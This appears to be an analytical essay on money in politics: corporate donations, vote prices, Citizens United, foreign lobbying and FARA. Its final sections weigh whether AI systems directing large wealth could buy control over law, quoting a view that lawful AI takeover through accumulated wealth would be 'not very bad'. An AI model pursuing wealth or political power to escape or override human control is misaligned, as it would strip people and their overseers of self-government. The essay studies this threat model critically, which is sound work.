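This figure is rough because some of the cheaper goods may also have been worse. Companies could have switched to secret bribes. The share of Lithuanians who reported paying a bribe fell from 34 percent in 2010 to 26 percent in 2012, but surveys of ordinary people are weak evidence about payments by companies. Still, the loss of the donors' advantage suggests that the ban cut off something valuable.

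Procurement rules may also limit what donors get. A Czech study, *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts*, found that a company that had given a party 10 percent more gained 0.5 to 0.6 percent more in contracts when the party took power. This effect appeared only in contracts awarded under looser procedures. Lithuania's experience suggests that strict procedures are not enough if the officials running them can still help a donor.

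### The price of a vote

A vote seems to cost much less in countries that restrict campaign spending. *The Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche and Cagé, 2018) estimated that an extra vote cost about €6 in French legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. The Brazilian study put the figure at $6.60 for challengers and $8.10 for incumbents. Winning a vote through television advertising in a US Senate race costs about $200.

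*The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, 2020) later added British elections and found that the price of a vote ranged from €2 to €93, depending on the party, year and country. Extreme parties paid up to ten times as much per vote as mainstream ones. Far-right campaigns won more votes for their money in districts where voting for the far right carried less stigma, so the price depends partly on what voters think of the party.

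To show that spending wins votes, Bekkouche and colleagues used France's 1995 ban on donations from companies and other organizations. President Chirac called the next legislative election a year early, in 1997, which left candidates little time to find new donors. For every euro a candidate had received from organizations in 1993, his total funds in 1997 were about 60 cents lower. Candidates who lost more money this way also lost more votes. When a candidate's share of all spending in the district fell by one percentage point, his vote share fell by 0.5 to 0.9 percent, or about 0.2 percentage points for a candidate with 30 percent of the vote.

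The main right-wing party had relied most on these donations and lost the 1997 election, so its unpopularity could have produced the same pattern. But the result also held in comparisons between candidates from the same party. The donations also did not predict changes in the parties' votes at earlier elections, which makes money a more convincing explanation.

Votes are probably cheaper in France because campaigns spend so little. Bekkouche and colleagues found that returns fall as spending rises, and they think this helps explain why American studies find small effects. France also bans political advertising on television and radio, so a candidate's leaflets and meetings have less to compete with.

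A low price doesn't mean that a rich person can buy a French election. In a district of 120,000 people, the cap under the French formula would be:

€38,000 + (€0.15 × 120,000) = €56,000

If the price stayed at €6 a vote, that would buy about 9,300 votes, nearly as many as $2 million of advertising might win in a US Senate race. But the French candidate can't spend any more after that, and his rivals can reach the same cap fairly easily. The state reimburses candidates who win more than 5 percent of the vote for up to 47.5 percent of the cap. So a cap can make each euro win more votes while sharply reducing the advantage a rich candidate can buy.

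Britain also restricts spending more than donations. Candidates face low spending caps, and national parties have had their own spending limits since 2000, but people and companies may give parties as much as they like.

### What Citizens United changed in the states

In the United States, the Citizens United ruling of 2010 created a natural experiment. Before the ruling, 23 states banned independent expenditures by companies, and 15 of them also banned those by unions. The ruling ended these bans but changed little in the other 27 states. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) reports that independent spending then rose by 127 percent in the states that lost their bans and by 48 percent in the others. In the affected states, companies' share of corporate and union spending also rose, from 44 to 68 percent.

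The ruling seems to have helped Republicans. Gilens and colleagues cite three studies that found Republican gains in state legislatures, including a 2016 study by Klumpp, Mialon and Williams. Harvey found that Republicans also gained when the Supreme Court struck down state spending limits in 1976. But Republicans did very well across the country in 2010, and their gains may have been larger in the affected states for reasons unrelated to the ruling.

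Older research found less evidence that bans mattered. La Raja and Schaffner (2012) used records from 49 states between 1935 and 2009 and found that bans on corporate spending had little effect on which party held power or whether incumbents won. But states chose these laws themselves, and those that banned corporate spending may already have differed from those that didn't. Studies of the 2010 ruling avoid that problem because the Court imposed the change on the states.

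Companies care more about the law than about which party wins, so Gilens and colleagues tracked five policies through 2016, scoring each from 0 to 100. A negative change in a score means the policy became friendlier to business or more conservative.

| Policy | Estimated effect of the ruling | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| Top corporate income tax rate | −2.8 | Yes |
| Rules that favor people suing companies | −3.0 | Yes |
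| Limits on taking private property for public use | +2.1 | No |
| Access to abortion | −2.2 | No |
| Gun control | −0.4 | No |

They conclude that the ruling changed policy where companies had the most at stake and not elsewhere. But the estimate for abortion is nearly as large as the one for corporate taxes, only less precise, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest. A general shift to the right could explain part of both estimates.

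The effect was to cut the tax rate by about 4 percent, for example from 7 percent to 6.7 percent. In the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not by unions, the cut was about 8 percent. We would expect a larger effect there if corporate money caused the cuts, because unions in those states gained no new freedom to spend against the cuts.

Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling over ten years and found no significant effect on state tax rates, tax revenue or the special deals that states offer to individual companies. They argue that the ruling had no effect on corporate tax rates, whereas Gilens and colleagues reported a small one.

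Their numbers don't justify that conclusion. For most tax rates, they could rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 percent, so they could easily have missed a 4 percent cut. If the rate would otherwise have been 7 percent, they could rule out a fall to 5 percent but not a fall to 6.7 percent. The published version, *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), more cautiously says the results allow for a moderate effect on corporate tax rates and revenue.

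Slattery and colleagues, like Harvey, compared changes in the affected states with changes in unaffected states, while Gilens and colleagues compared each affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose policies had changed similarly before 2010. The mix may match the affected state more closely, but it also gives researchers more choices that can influence the result.

Together, the studies suggest that the ruling cut corporate taxes slightly or not at all. A cut of 0.28 percentage points would save a company with $100 million of taxable profit about $280,000 a year, a useful saving but far from control over law. Slattery and colleagues suggest two reasons the effect might be small. Multinational companies can already avoid much of their state tax, and the old bans may never have limited corporate influence much. Companies in those states could still lobby, and their owners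 could spend their own money.

### Which rules matter

The effects of changing a rule depend on how much money the rule stops. Lithuania's ban removed a major source of party funds and replaced much of it with public money. Citizens United added one more way to spend money on politics in states where wealthy people already had several. Independent spending by companies and unions was still only about a fifth of what candidates for governor and state legislatures raised.

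Parties and electoral systems also seem to affect what money can buy. Boas and colleagues argue that Brazilian politicians had unusually strong reasons to seek corporate money. Few voters felt loyal to any party except the Workers' Party, and an average of 15 parties ran in each district. Under Brazil's open-list system, candidates also competed with members of their own party, so a party label did little to distinguish them. Campaign contact in the United States likewise works better in primaries, where all the candidates share a label.

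This suggests that strong parties make it harder to buy votes, but not necessarily favors. A strong party in government can control who gets paid. In Brazil, the Workers' Party had the most loyal voters and was the only party whose donors gained contracts.

How business is organized may also affect demand for favors. Boas and colleagues cite research showing that companies in Germany, Norway and Denmark give little to parties, and mostly for ideological reasons. Strong business associations there give companies a say in policy. Companies in the United States and Britain give more and pay closer attention to who can deliver what they want. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the effects of a rule change within one country.

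Independent courts can either restrict or expand the use of money in politics. Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations, while the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending. Courts more reliably enforce whatever rules exist, including laws against bribery and laws that protect property.

### Where wealth buys favors outright, or rulers take it

Where enforcement is weak, companies can use donations to pay for contracts. In 1993, investigators found that Brazilian construction companies had paid members of the congressional budget committee up to 3 percent of a project's value for getting it approved. Brazil legalized corporate donations that year, and companies continued the payments as donations because this was less risky. In a 2011 scandal, the alleged price was 4 to 5 percent of the contract.

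A 3 percent kickback buys contracts worth 33 times the payment, and a 5 percent one buys contracts worth 20 times. Both ratios fall within the range of 14 to 39 that Boas and colleagues estimated from legal donations. The similarity is striking, but it doesn't prove that the donations were bribes.

The Car Wash scandal, which led to Brazil's reforms, involved the state oil company Petrobras and the country's largest construction companies. The Brazilian Report (2018) describes how companies paid bribes as campaign donations in return for large contracts with state-owned companies. The arrangement was very profitable for years, but by late 2017 investigators had uncovered more than R$6 billion in bribes and secured 93 convictions.

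Wealth can also buy office more directly where institutions are weak or a fortune is huge relative to the country, as Ivanishvili's was in Georgia. But a ruler who faces no independent court can seize a rich person's fortune as well as serve their interests. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, was Russia's richest man when he funded opposition parties in the early 2000s. The authorities arrested him in 2003 and charged him with fraud and tax evasion. They then used huge tax claims to force the sale of Yukos's main production unit, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

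Many observers saw the case as punishment for his politics. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights but ruled that a political motive had not been proven. Whatever the motive, his wealth did not protect him from the state.

The risk of seizure can make political influence worth much less than it first appears. Suppose a businessman buys a monopoly that earns $100 million a year, but each year there is a 20 percent chance that the ruler will take the monopoly before he receives that year's payment. He would expect to collect about $357 million over ten years, instead of the $1 billion he would collect with no risk of seizure. He also has to keep the ruler's favor, so he may be unable to use his wealth to oppose the government.

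## Foreign money: influence without a vote

Khodorkovsky was a citizen and could fund parties in his own country. Foreign governments and companies that want something from Washington can't vote, run for office, give to candidates or buy advertisements telling Americans how to vote. Many spend heavily on American politics anyway, which makes them the closest human example of a wealthy but politically excluded group.

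### What the law forbids and allows

Congress enacted the ban in stages, as Kavanaugh (2011) recounts in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, the leading decision on it. In 1966, Congress barred agents of foreign governments and companies from contributing to candidates. In 1974, it extended the ban to all foreign citizens except permanent residents. Foreign money could still go to parties, and a Senate committee found that foreign citizens had used such gifts in the 1996 elections to buy access to officials. In 2002, Congress banned those gifts too, along with foreign independent expenditures.

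Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to Barack Obama's campaign and hand out flyers for him in Central Park. Both were illegal, so he sued. He pointed out that children and American companies can't vote either, yet they may spend money on elections. Kavanaugh answered that the ban exists to keep out people who don't belong to the American political community, so it doesn't have to cover everyone who lacks a vote. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in January 2012 (FEC, 2012).

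The decision also left foreigners other ways to influence American politics. It does not cover issue advertisements, and Kavanaugh warned against reading it as support for a ban on lobbying. A foreign steel company can't tell Ohioans to vote against a senator, but it may pay for an advertisement that calls her tariffs a tax on families, if viewers could reasonably see it as something other than an appeal to vote against her. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* argues that this reading lets foreign governments spend millions on elections by avoiding a few phrases. That is a real risk, but a broader ban could also stop foreign residents from speaking about public policy.

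| Owner of the money | Vote | Give to federal candidates | Independent expenditures | Lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes, capped | Yes | Yes |
| US company | No | Only through a PAC | Yes | Yes |
| US subsidiary of a foreign company | No | Only through a PAC | Yes, with conditions | Yes |
| Foreign government or company | No | No | No | Yes, if disclosed |

US subsidiaries of foreign companies may spend money on elections if it comes from their American earnings and no foreign national takes part in the decision. An American manager may still know what the parent company wants. Minnesota passed a law that treats companies with a certain amount of foreign ownership as foreign. According to Ballotpedia's *Twenty-five states weigh legislation on foreign funding in elections* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the thresholds were so low that the law was really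 an attack on corporate speech.

Lobbying for a foreign government is legal if the lobbyist registers under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. These lobbyists must report every meeting they hold for the client, including the date and the official's name. Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison. Most foreign companies avoid these rules by registering under the ordinary lobbying law, which doesn't require them to name the officials they met (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, *Foreign Influence in US Politics*, 2023).

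Even FARA filings omit facts the public might want to know. ACDC's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) describes foreigners under investigation at home who hire lobbyists in Washington. The lobbyists don't have to disclose the investigations. Prosecutors in two countries have looked into whether such payments involved money laundering or campaign finance offenses.

### Foreign money in ballot campaigns

The federal ban generally doesn't apply to ballot measures. The Supreme Court has distinguished votes on issues from votes on candidates since 1978, and the Federal Election Commission applied that distinction to foreign money in 2021. Kavanaugh thought Congress could reasonably see less danger in ballot campaigns. But the sponsor of a winning ballot measure writes the law himself, as California's billionaires did with Proposition 42. A foreign billionaire could try the same in a state without its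 own ban.

States have been closing this gap quickly. Nine banned foreign contributions to ballot campaigns in the first half of 2025, according to Steptoe's *Steps to Take as States Expand Foreign Influence Bans*. By February 2026, 23 states had such bans, according to Ballotpedia's *Foreign funding in elections*, and 25 were considering bills on foreign money in elections.

Much of the pressure to restrict foreign money came from the case of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire. He gave nearly $280 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal nonprofit that spent $130 million on ballot campaigns in 26 states. These figures come from an advocacy report summarized in 101.1 FM The Answer's *States are increasingly taking election integrity measures*. They don't show that his money paid for the campaigns, because the fund has other donors. Some states have responded by restricting both foreign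 donors and Americans who receive foreign money. Opponents of the Kansas law argue in court that it could block a US citizen's donation because a foreigner once gave that citizen money.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage, and she disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force (Danilewitz, Chakravarty et al., *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told a House committee that the administration was systematically dismantling the country's defenses against foreign influence (Weissman, 2026).

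But in September 2025, a presidential memorandum made enforcing FARA a priority again for nonprofits and for Americans with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update*. By June 2026, a jury had convicted David Rivera, a former Florida congressman accused of secretly lobbying for Venezuela (FARA.us). In August 2026, however, the Justice Department said it planned to widen the FARA exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). Nonprofits with foreign donors now seem to face more risk than foreign companies with ordinary business before Congress.

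### How outsiders get a hearing

A foreign government can hire lobbyists to seek influence in the United States without votes or campaign contributions. In 2010, South Korea hired the law firm Akin Gump to promote a trade agreement between the two countries. The firm proposed a fee of $50,000 a month and assigned two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, to the work. It promised meetings with leaders in the White House and Congress and planned to recruit national security experts to form an "echo chamber" in favor of the deal (Roll Call's *Lobbyists Ready for Fight Over South Korean Trade Pact* (2010)).

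The Korean government also organized people who could vote. Roll Call's *Koreans Stump for Trade Pact* (2011) describes the government's first full effort to mobilize Korean-Americans to lobby Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce ran its own campaign for the trade agreement because its members wanted to sell more in Korea. Congress approved the deal in October 2011. With so many American companies on the same side, it is hard to say what Korea's money added.

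Hye Young You's *Dynamic lobbying* (2023) uses ten years of FARA reports on this campaign to show that the lobbyists contacted a wide range of politicians, and that the timing, intensity and strategy of the contacts depended on each politician's position in Congress. A foreign client needs someone who knows whom to approach at each stage of a bill. But lobbyists have their own relationships to protect. Another study, co-written by Hye Young You, found that lobbyists screen potential clients on behalf of like-minded politicians, so money doesn't guarantee an introduction.

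Lobbyists can also give their own money to candidates, as long as the client doesn't reimburse them. Those with foreign clients gave more than $7 million to state and federal campaigns between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreign agents pump cash into campaigns ahead of 2026 elections* (2026). Some of the main recipients sat on committees handling matters important to those clients. A legislator who values a lobbyist's donations has a reason to meet the lobbyist's foreign client, though the donations may also serve the lobbyist's other clients or own political views.

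Foreign companies can gain local allies by building a factory, because its workers are voters with a stake in the company's success. Mississippi gave the Japanese tire maker Yokohama a $325 million subsidy, and both of the state's senators met often with foreign agents during the process. Subsidiaries of foreign companies received almost 24 percent of the corporate subsidies in Grotteria and colleagues' data for 2000 to 2018.

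Experts at think tanks can make a foreign government's case sound independent. In 2024, prosecutors accused Sue Mi Terry, a well-known Korea analyst, of secretly working for South Korea's government in return for luxury goods and money for her research. She denied it, and the Justice Department later deferred the prosecution (FARA.us). Open grants to research groups are legal and common, and it is hard to tell whether the money changed an expert's opinion or went to someone who already agreed with the funder.

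### What the lobbying buys

*Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy* (2006), the classic study by Kishore Gawande, Pravin Krishna and Michael Robbins, compared American industries and found that tariffs and other trade barriers were lower where foreign lobbying was heavier. This result is informative because exporters have the most reason to lobby against high tariffs, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But exporters may also lobby most where low tariffs already let them sell a lot. Gawande and colleagues point out that foreign influence could help Americans by lowering tariffs and therefore prices.

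Grotteria and colleagues used FARA reports to build a much larger dataset of more than 230,000 meetings between foreign countries' lobbyists and American officials from 2000 to 2018. They compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for factors such as trade and national income. They estimated that doubling a country's meetings with legislators was associated with about 7 percent more US aid, and that doubling its meetings with an agency was associated with about 18 percent more aid from that agency.

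Countries in the data received an average of $174 million a year, and 7 percent of that is about $12 million. The median was only $16 million, and 7 percent of that is about $1.1 million. Suppose a country doubled its meetings with legislators by hiring a second firm at $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. If the meetings caused the extra aid, the average recipient would get about $20 for each dollar it spent, and the median recipient less than $2.

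The meetings may not have caused the aid. A country may send lobbyists because Congress is already considering a large aid package for it. The estimate for legislators is also only borderline statistically significant after the adjustments.

To get closer to cause and effect, Grotteria and colleagues compared companies after a legislator's death, based on whether lobbyists for their home countries had met the legislator. For companies from countries whose lobbyists had, the chance of getting a subsidy in the legislator's area fell by 5 percentage points relative to the others, and the subsidy amount fell by 70 percent. The gap closed after about three years, perhaps because the countries found new contacts.

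The death of a legislator is close to random, so this is the best evidence that foreign connections have value. But the 70 percent figure may add little to the first figure. The study appears to add one dollar to each subsidy and then take the logarithm, and on that scale a fall from $1 million to nothing counts as a drop of 13.8. If that happened in 5 percent of cases and no other subsidy changed, the average drop would be 0.69, which looks like a 69 percent drop.

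Legislators who met a country's lobbyists were also more likely to sponsor tariff bills that favored it. The chance that a legislator would sponsor such a bill in a given month was 0.04 percent, and 0.09 percent with one meeting, which is more than double but still less than one in a thousand. However, legislators may have met the lobbyists because they were already working on the bill.

Total spending is a poor guide to foreign influence. China spent $418 million on FARA registrants between 2016 and mid-2024, more than any other country, but most of it went to two state media outlets with tiny American audiences (Quincy Institute, *New Research*, 2024). The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, concludes that China spends almost nothing on traditional lobbying. Carter's *Statement for the Record* (2023), however, describes lobbying Congress as a key part of China's strategy. They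 may disagree partly because FARA totals leave out spending by Chinese companies that register under the ordinary lobbying law.

### When the public turns against a country

Grotteria and colleagues found no sign that legislators who met foreign lobbyists lost donations or elections as a result, but voters rarely hear about such meetings. *Sleeping with the enemy* (Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) studies 17 cases in which a country suddenly became unpopular, including Saudi Arabia after the September 11 attacks and France after it opposed the invasion of Iraq. It compares politicians whom the country's lobbyists had contacted unusually often over the previous two years with those who had less contact.

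After the bad news, donations from local constituents to the closely connected politicians fell relative to the others, so constituents evidently can punish foreign ties. These politicians had also spoken more warmly about the country in congressional hearings than their colleagues did, but most of that difference disappeared after the news.

The lobbying continued, but exposure made some allies more cautious and led the lobbyists to seek others. Closely connected politicians had more contact with the country's lobbyists by phone and email, which is harder for voters to notice, while politicians with weaker ties met them in person more often and spoke more favorably about the country.

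### Covert influence

Some governments try to influence voters secretly instead of using lobbyists. Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Many people concluded that the company had helped elect Donald Trump.

In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and checked which posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Most of it went to strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

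Users with more exposure to the fake accounts did not change their opinions or votes in any measurable way. This fits the experiments in which campaigns' own messages rarely changed votes in general elections. But 1,500 people are too few to rule out a very small effect, which could matter in a close election. Eady and colleagues also didn't study Facebook or the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. American journalists covered the leak heavily, so it could have reached far more voters than the fake accounts.

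This evidence doesn't show that open influence always works better than secret influence. The lobbying studies measure aid and subsidies, which a few officials can grant, while the Russian accounts were meant to change the minds of millions of voters. Secretly paying someone who already has access to officials could be much more effective. Researchers mostly learn about such payments when someone gets caught, so they know little about the successful ones.

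### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like a foreign funder, an AI system with wealth would need to hire people or find Americans who wanted the same thing. Voters might turn against those people if they learned that an AI system was behind them. The evidence on foreign money suggests that such help is easy to hire, and that exposure makes influence harder but does not end it.

But much of a foreign government's influence doesn't come from money. South Korea hosts American troops and could open its market in return for a trade deal. Other governments can offer military bases, oil or a treaty. An official who meets a lobbyist for such a country is also thinking about how the country could help or harm the United States. The estimates for aid can't fully separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of this bargaining power, so an owner with no army or territory would probably get less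 for the same spending.

Foreign companies are a closer match because they have no armies either. But they can ask their governments for help, and the connections that mattered in the study of legislators' deaths were made by countries' lobbyists.

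## Would AI-held wealth buy control over law?

An AI system with a fortune would have no army, territory or home government to bargain with, so its power over the law would depend heavily on what money can buy. The argument that it could buy control has four premises:

1. AI systems come to direct very large wealth.
2. The law lets them spend it on politics, in their own names or through people and companies.
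3. Money on that scale changes policy even against opposition.
4. Neither public backlash nor seizure of the wealth reverses the gains.

If all four premises hold, AI systems could decide what the law is, including what it allows AI systems to do. Nobody can test this directly because no AI system openly controls such a fortune, but the evidence on human political spending is relevant to each premise.

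### Dependence, trade or confiscation

In the bleakest account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), no AI system has to seek power. The paper argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labor, taxes and soldiers, and will need them less if AI systems do most of the work. States funded by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". The precedent is the rentier state, which has less need to please taxpayers because it lives on income such as oil revenue.

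The precedent is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil income, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. Established democracies might therefore resist this kind of decay for a long time.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, expects AI systems with unusual goals to trade with humans rather than fight them. In the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Barnett argued that they could "accumulate wealth and power lawfully by selling their services to others". He reasoned that war is expensive and might fail, while a system whose goal was to own paperclips could buy them. He thinks peaceful takeovers, in which AI systems lawfully gain almost all the wealth, would be "not very bad by themselves". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also thinks a world run largely by AI could be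 desirable, replied that such systems might later decide humans used too many resources and cut people's rights "via legitimate means".

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, in order to prevent violence between them and humans. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent from fighting. Both should therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. Property and contract rights make such a peace worth keeping because they support trade, which keeps adding to what both sides have.

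This is a good reason for AI systems to avoid war, but it has little bearing on politics, because a peaceful division can still shift every year if one side can pay for better terms.

Others doubt that humans would let AI systems keep the money. A commenter on *Beyond control: the strategic case for AI rights* asked whether humans would have a huge incentive to "simply pass a law to confiscate it" if they still made the laws.

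### Who would own the money?

Current law generally treats AI systems as tools or products that can't own anything, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). Governments have shown little interest in changing this. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that the European Union withdrew a proposal for "electronic personhood".

But an AI system could direct wealth without owning it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) discusses the Roman *peculium*, which let slaves do business although they had no legal personality. The slave managed the property, but the master owned it and could take it back. An AI system could similarly run a company that people legally own. If the system earns more than they could, they may approve whatever it suggests. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies in this direction because companies that insist on close human oversight will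 be slower.

So the first premise is plausible in a weak form, in which AI systems direct wealth that humans legally own. The owners can easily stop the spending if they understand what the system is doing and are willing to give up some profit.

A US company run this way could already lobby, sue, fund super PACs and pay for ballot campaigns, since the law regulates the company rather than the software that advises it. Legal personhood might give AI systems political rights of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares them with companies, which can own property and sue, and whose speech the Constitution protects under *Citizens United*. But the justices in that case described companies as associations of citizens, and an AI system has no members. Judges could instead follow the *Bluman* decision and treat AI systems, like foreigners, as outside the American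 political community.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights, such as the right to make campaign contributions, but they suggest that the law could forbid AI "investments in political influence". Regulators could enforce such a ban fairly easily against a system that spent money in its own name. This would be much harder if a company's managers insisted that they, and not an AI system, had made the decision, just as it is hard to prove that a foreign parent company influenced its American subsidiary's political spending.

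### One percent of a trillion dollars

Suppose AI systems direct $1 trillion and spend 1 percent of it on American politics each year. Over a two-year election cycle, that comes to:

$1 trillion × 1% × 2 = $20 billion

The 2026 federal elections cost a projected $11.9 billion, so the AI systems could spend about 1.7 times as much as all the candidates, parties and outside groups combined. Their fortune would grow even after spending that much if their investments earned more than 1 percent a year.

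The estimated price of a vote in Senate advertising, $200, is for the first few thousand votes and can't be applied to very large sums. At that price, $20 billion would buy 100 million votes, close to the entire turnout in a typical midterm, but most of those people would never change their votes over an advertisement.

The formula Milyo used for competitive House races accounts for diminishing returns. Starting from $4.6 million, each doubling of a campaign's money adds the same number of percentage points. The table applies it to 100 close races, with the money divided equally among the favored candidates.

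| Extra money per candidate | Cost for 100 races | Gain, using Levitt | Gain, using Stratmann | Gain, using Gerber |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $4.6 million | $460 million | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 2.3 points | 9.5 points | 18 points |
| $200 million | $20 billion | 2.7 points | 11.5 points | 22 points |

The first row costs about $460 million, roughly what Elon Musk spent in 2026. Increasing spending from $10 billion to $20 billion adds no more than that first $460 million did. If a candidate heading for a 47–53 defeat received $200 million, she would still lose narrowly on Levitt's estimate but win in a landslide on Gerber's.

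Neither prediction is reliable at this scale, because the formula comes from far smaller campaigns and assumes that the other side doesn't respond. But even a 2-point shift in each of 100 close races could decide which party controls the House. That would not amount to control over law, because the winners would still have voters, parties and beliefs of their own, and the Senate, the president and the courts could still stop them.

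### What human donors can't do

An AI system might get more influence from the same money than a human donor would, partly because it could be more patient. Human donors lose interest or die, and candidates' chances of winning fall when a major supporter dies. A fund run by an AI system could pursue one change in the law for 50 years, about as long as it took to get from Buckley to the 2026 ruling on party spending. Baumgartner expects new money to change policy mainly if it stays mobilized for a long time. But companies now replace their AI models within months, and a new model may not continue its predecessor's plans.

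Copies of the same system might also avoid free riding. If copies of one AI system ran all 100 companies that stood to gain from a tax break, and cared about the total gain, they would split the cost of lobbying for it.

Different AI systems might find it harder to coordinate. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points out that even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information or can't commit to keeping their promises. Sharing their code might not help, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AI systems themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that rival systems might solve this problem by building a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Without something like that, they could end up funding opposite sides, as the AI industry's two super PAC networks did in 2026.

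Expert labor would also be cheap. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own purposes and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists gain influence by doing work for legislators who already agree with them. AI systems could supply every such legislator with research, draft amendments and vote counts on thousands of obscure clauses.

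Lower costs wouldn't increase influence in proportion, though. In Kang's study of energy policy, spending 3,000 times as much made lobbying only ten times as effective. If that pattern holds, a budget that bought ten times as much lobbying would only have about twice the effect. Legislators will have AI systems too, so lobbyists' free research will be worth less to them. Personal connections, which clients also pay lobbyists for, would still be scarce.

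### Persuading voters directly

AI systems could also talk to voters directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, people in Britain discussed policy issues by text with an AI system or another person. Their human partners included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

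The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

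The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI that beat them.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. So a dollar might buy more persuasion than the research on television suggests. But the participants had agreed to take part, while a voter can ignore a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures its effect on people who have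 to see the message, and does not measure whether they consider such outreach legitimate.

Ballot measures look more vulnerable than general elections for Congress because voters have no party label to follow. California's billionaire tax finished 2.8 points short of half the vote. If conversations with an AI system had won over a net 10 percent of participants, supporters would have needed to reach 28 percent of voters to close the gap. That is a lot of people, but automated conversations are cheap. The tax's opponents could have used the same method, though, and they had more than ten times as much money.

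### Would governments tax or take the money?

Assadi thinks seizure of AI-held wealth is less likely than it looks. The total wealth of Alaska, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. He thinks they don't do this mainly because it would destroy trust in property everywhere and cause an economic disaster. Seizing AI-held wealth could frighten human investors in the same way.

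But Alaskans can vote, and other Americans care about them. Salib and Goldstein offer a closer comparison in foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship. These groups lack some or all political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would end the trade that makes their presence useful. But foreign companies also have home governments that can retaliate on their behalf, and AI systems might not.

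A government may also seize wealth when doing so is unwise. In the 1830s, the Jackson administration took the Cherokees' land despite U.S. treaties with them. Assadi argues that the United States would have done better to respect the treaties, since the seizure made other tribes less willing to negotiate. In 2026, 47 percent of California's voters supported a one-time tax on billionaires, who are citizens and could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it. Voters would probably have less sympathy for AI systems than for billionaires. They have already turned against the AI industry, and several candidates have won after attacking its political spending.

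The law also gives AI systems little protection. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate the legal owner when it takes private property. If that owner is a human acting for an AI system, he might take the money himself, and the system couldn't sue him for it.

A government is less likely to seize AI-held wealth if it depends on the tax revenue. Suppose taxes on AI-run companies pay for most pensions and schools. A legislator who wanted to take the companies' wealth would have to explain what would replace the revenue if they shrank or left. Gavin Newsom used a version of this argument against the billionaire tax. The AI systems would gain this power without spending anything on politics, so limits on campaign spending would not reduce it. They would have less power if they relied on data centers and power plants that are hard to move.

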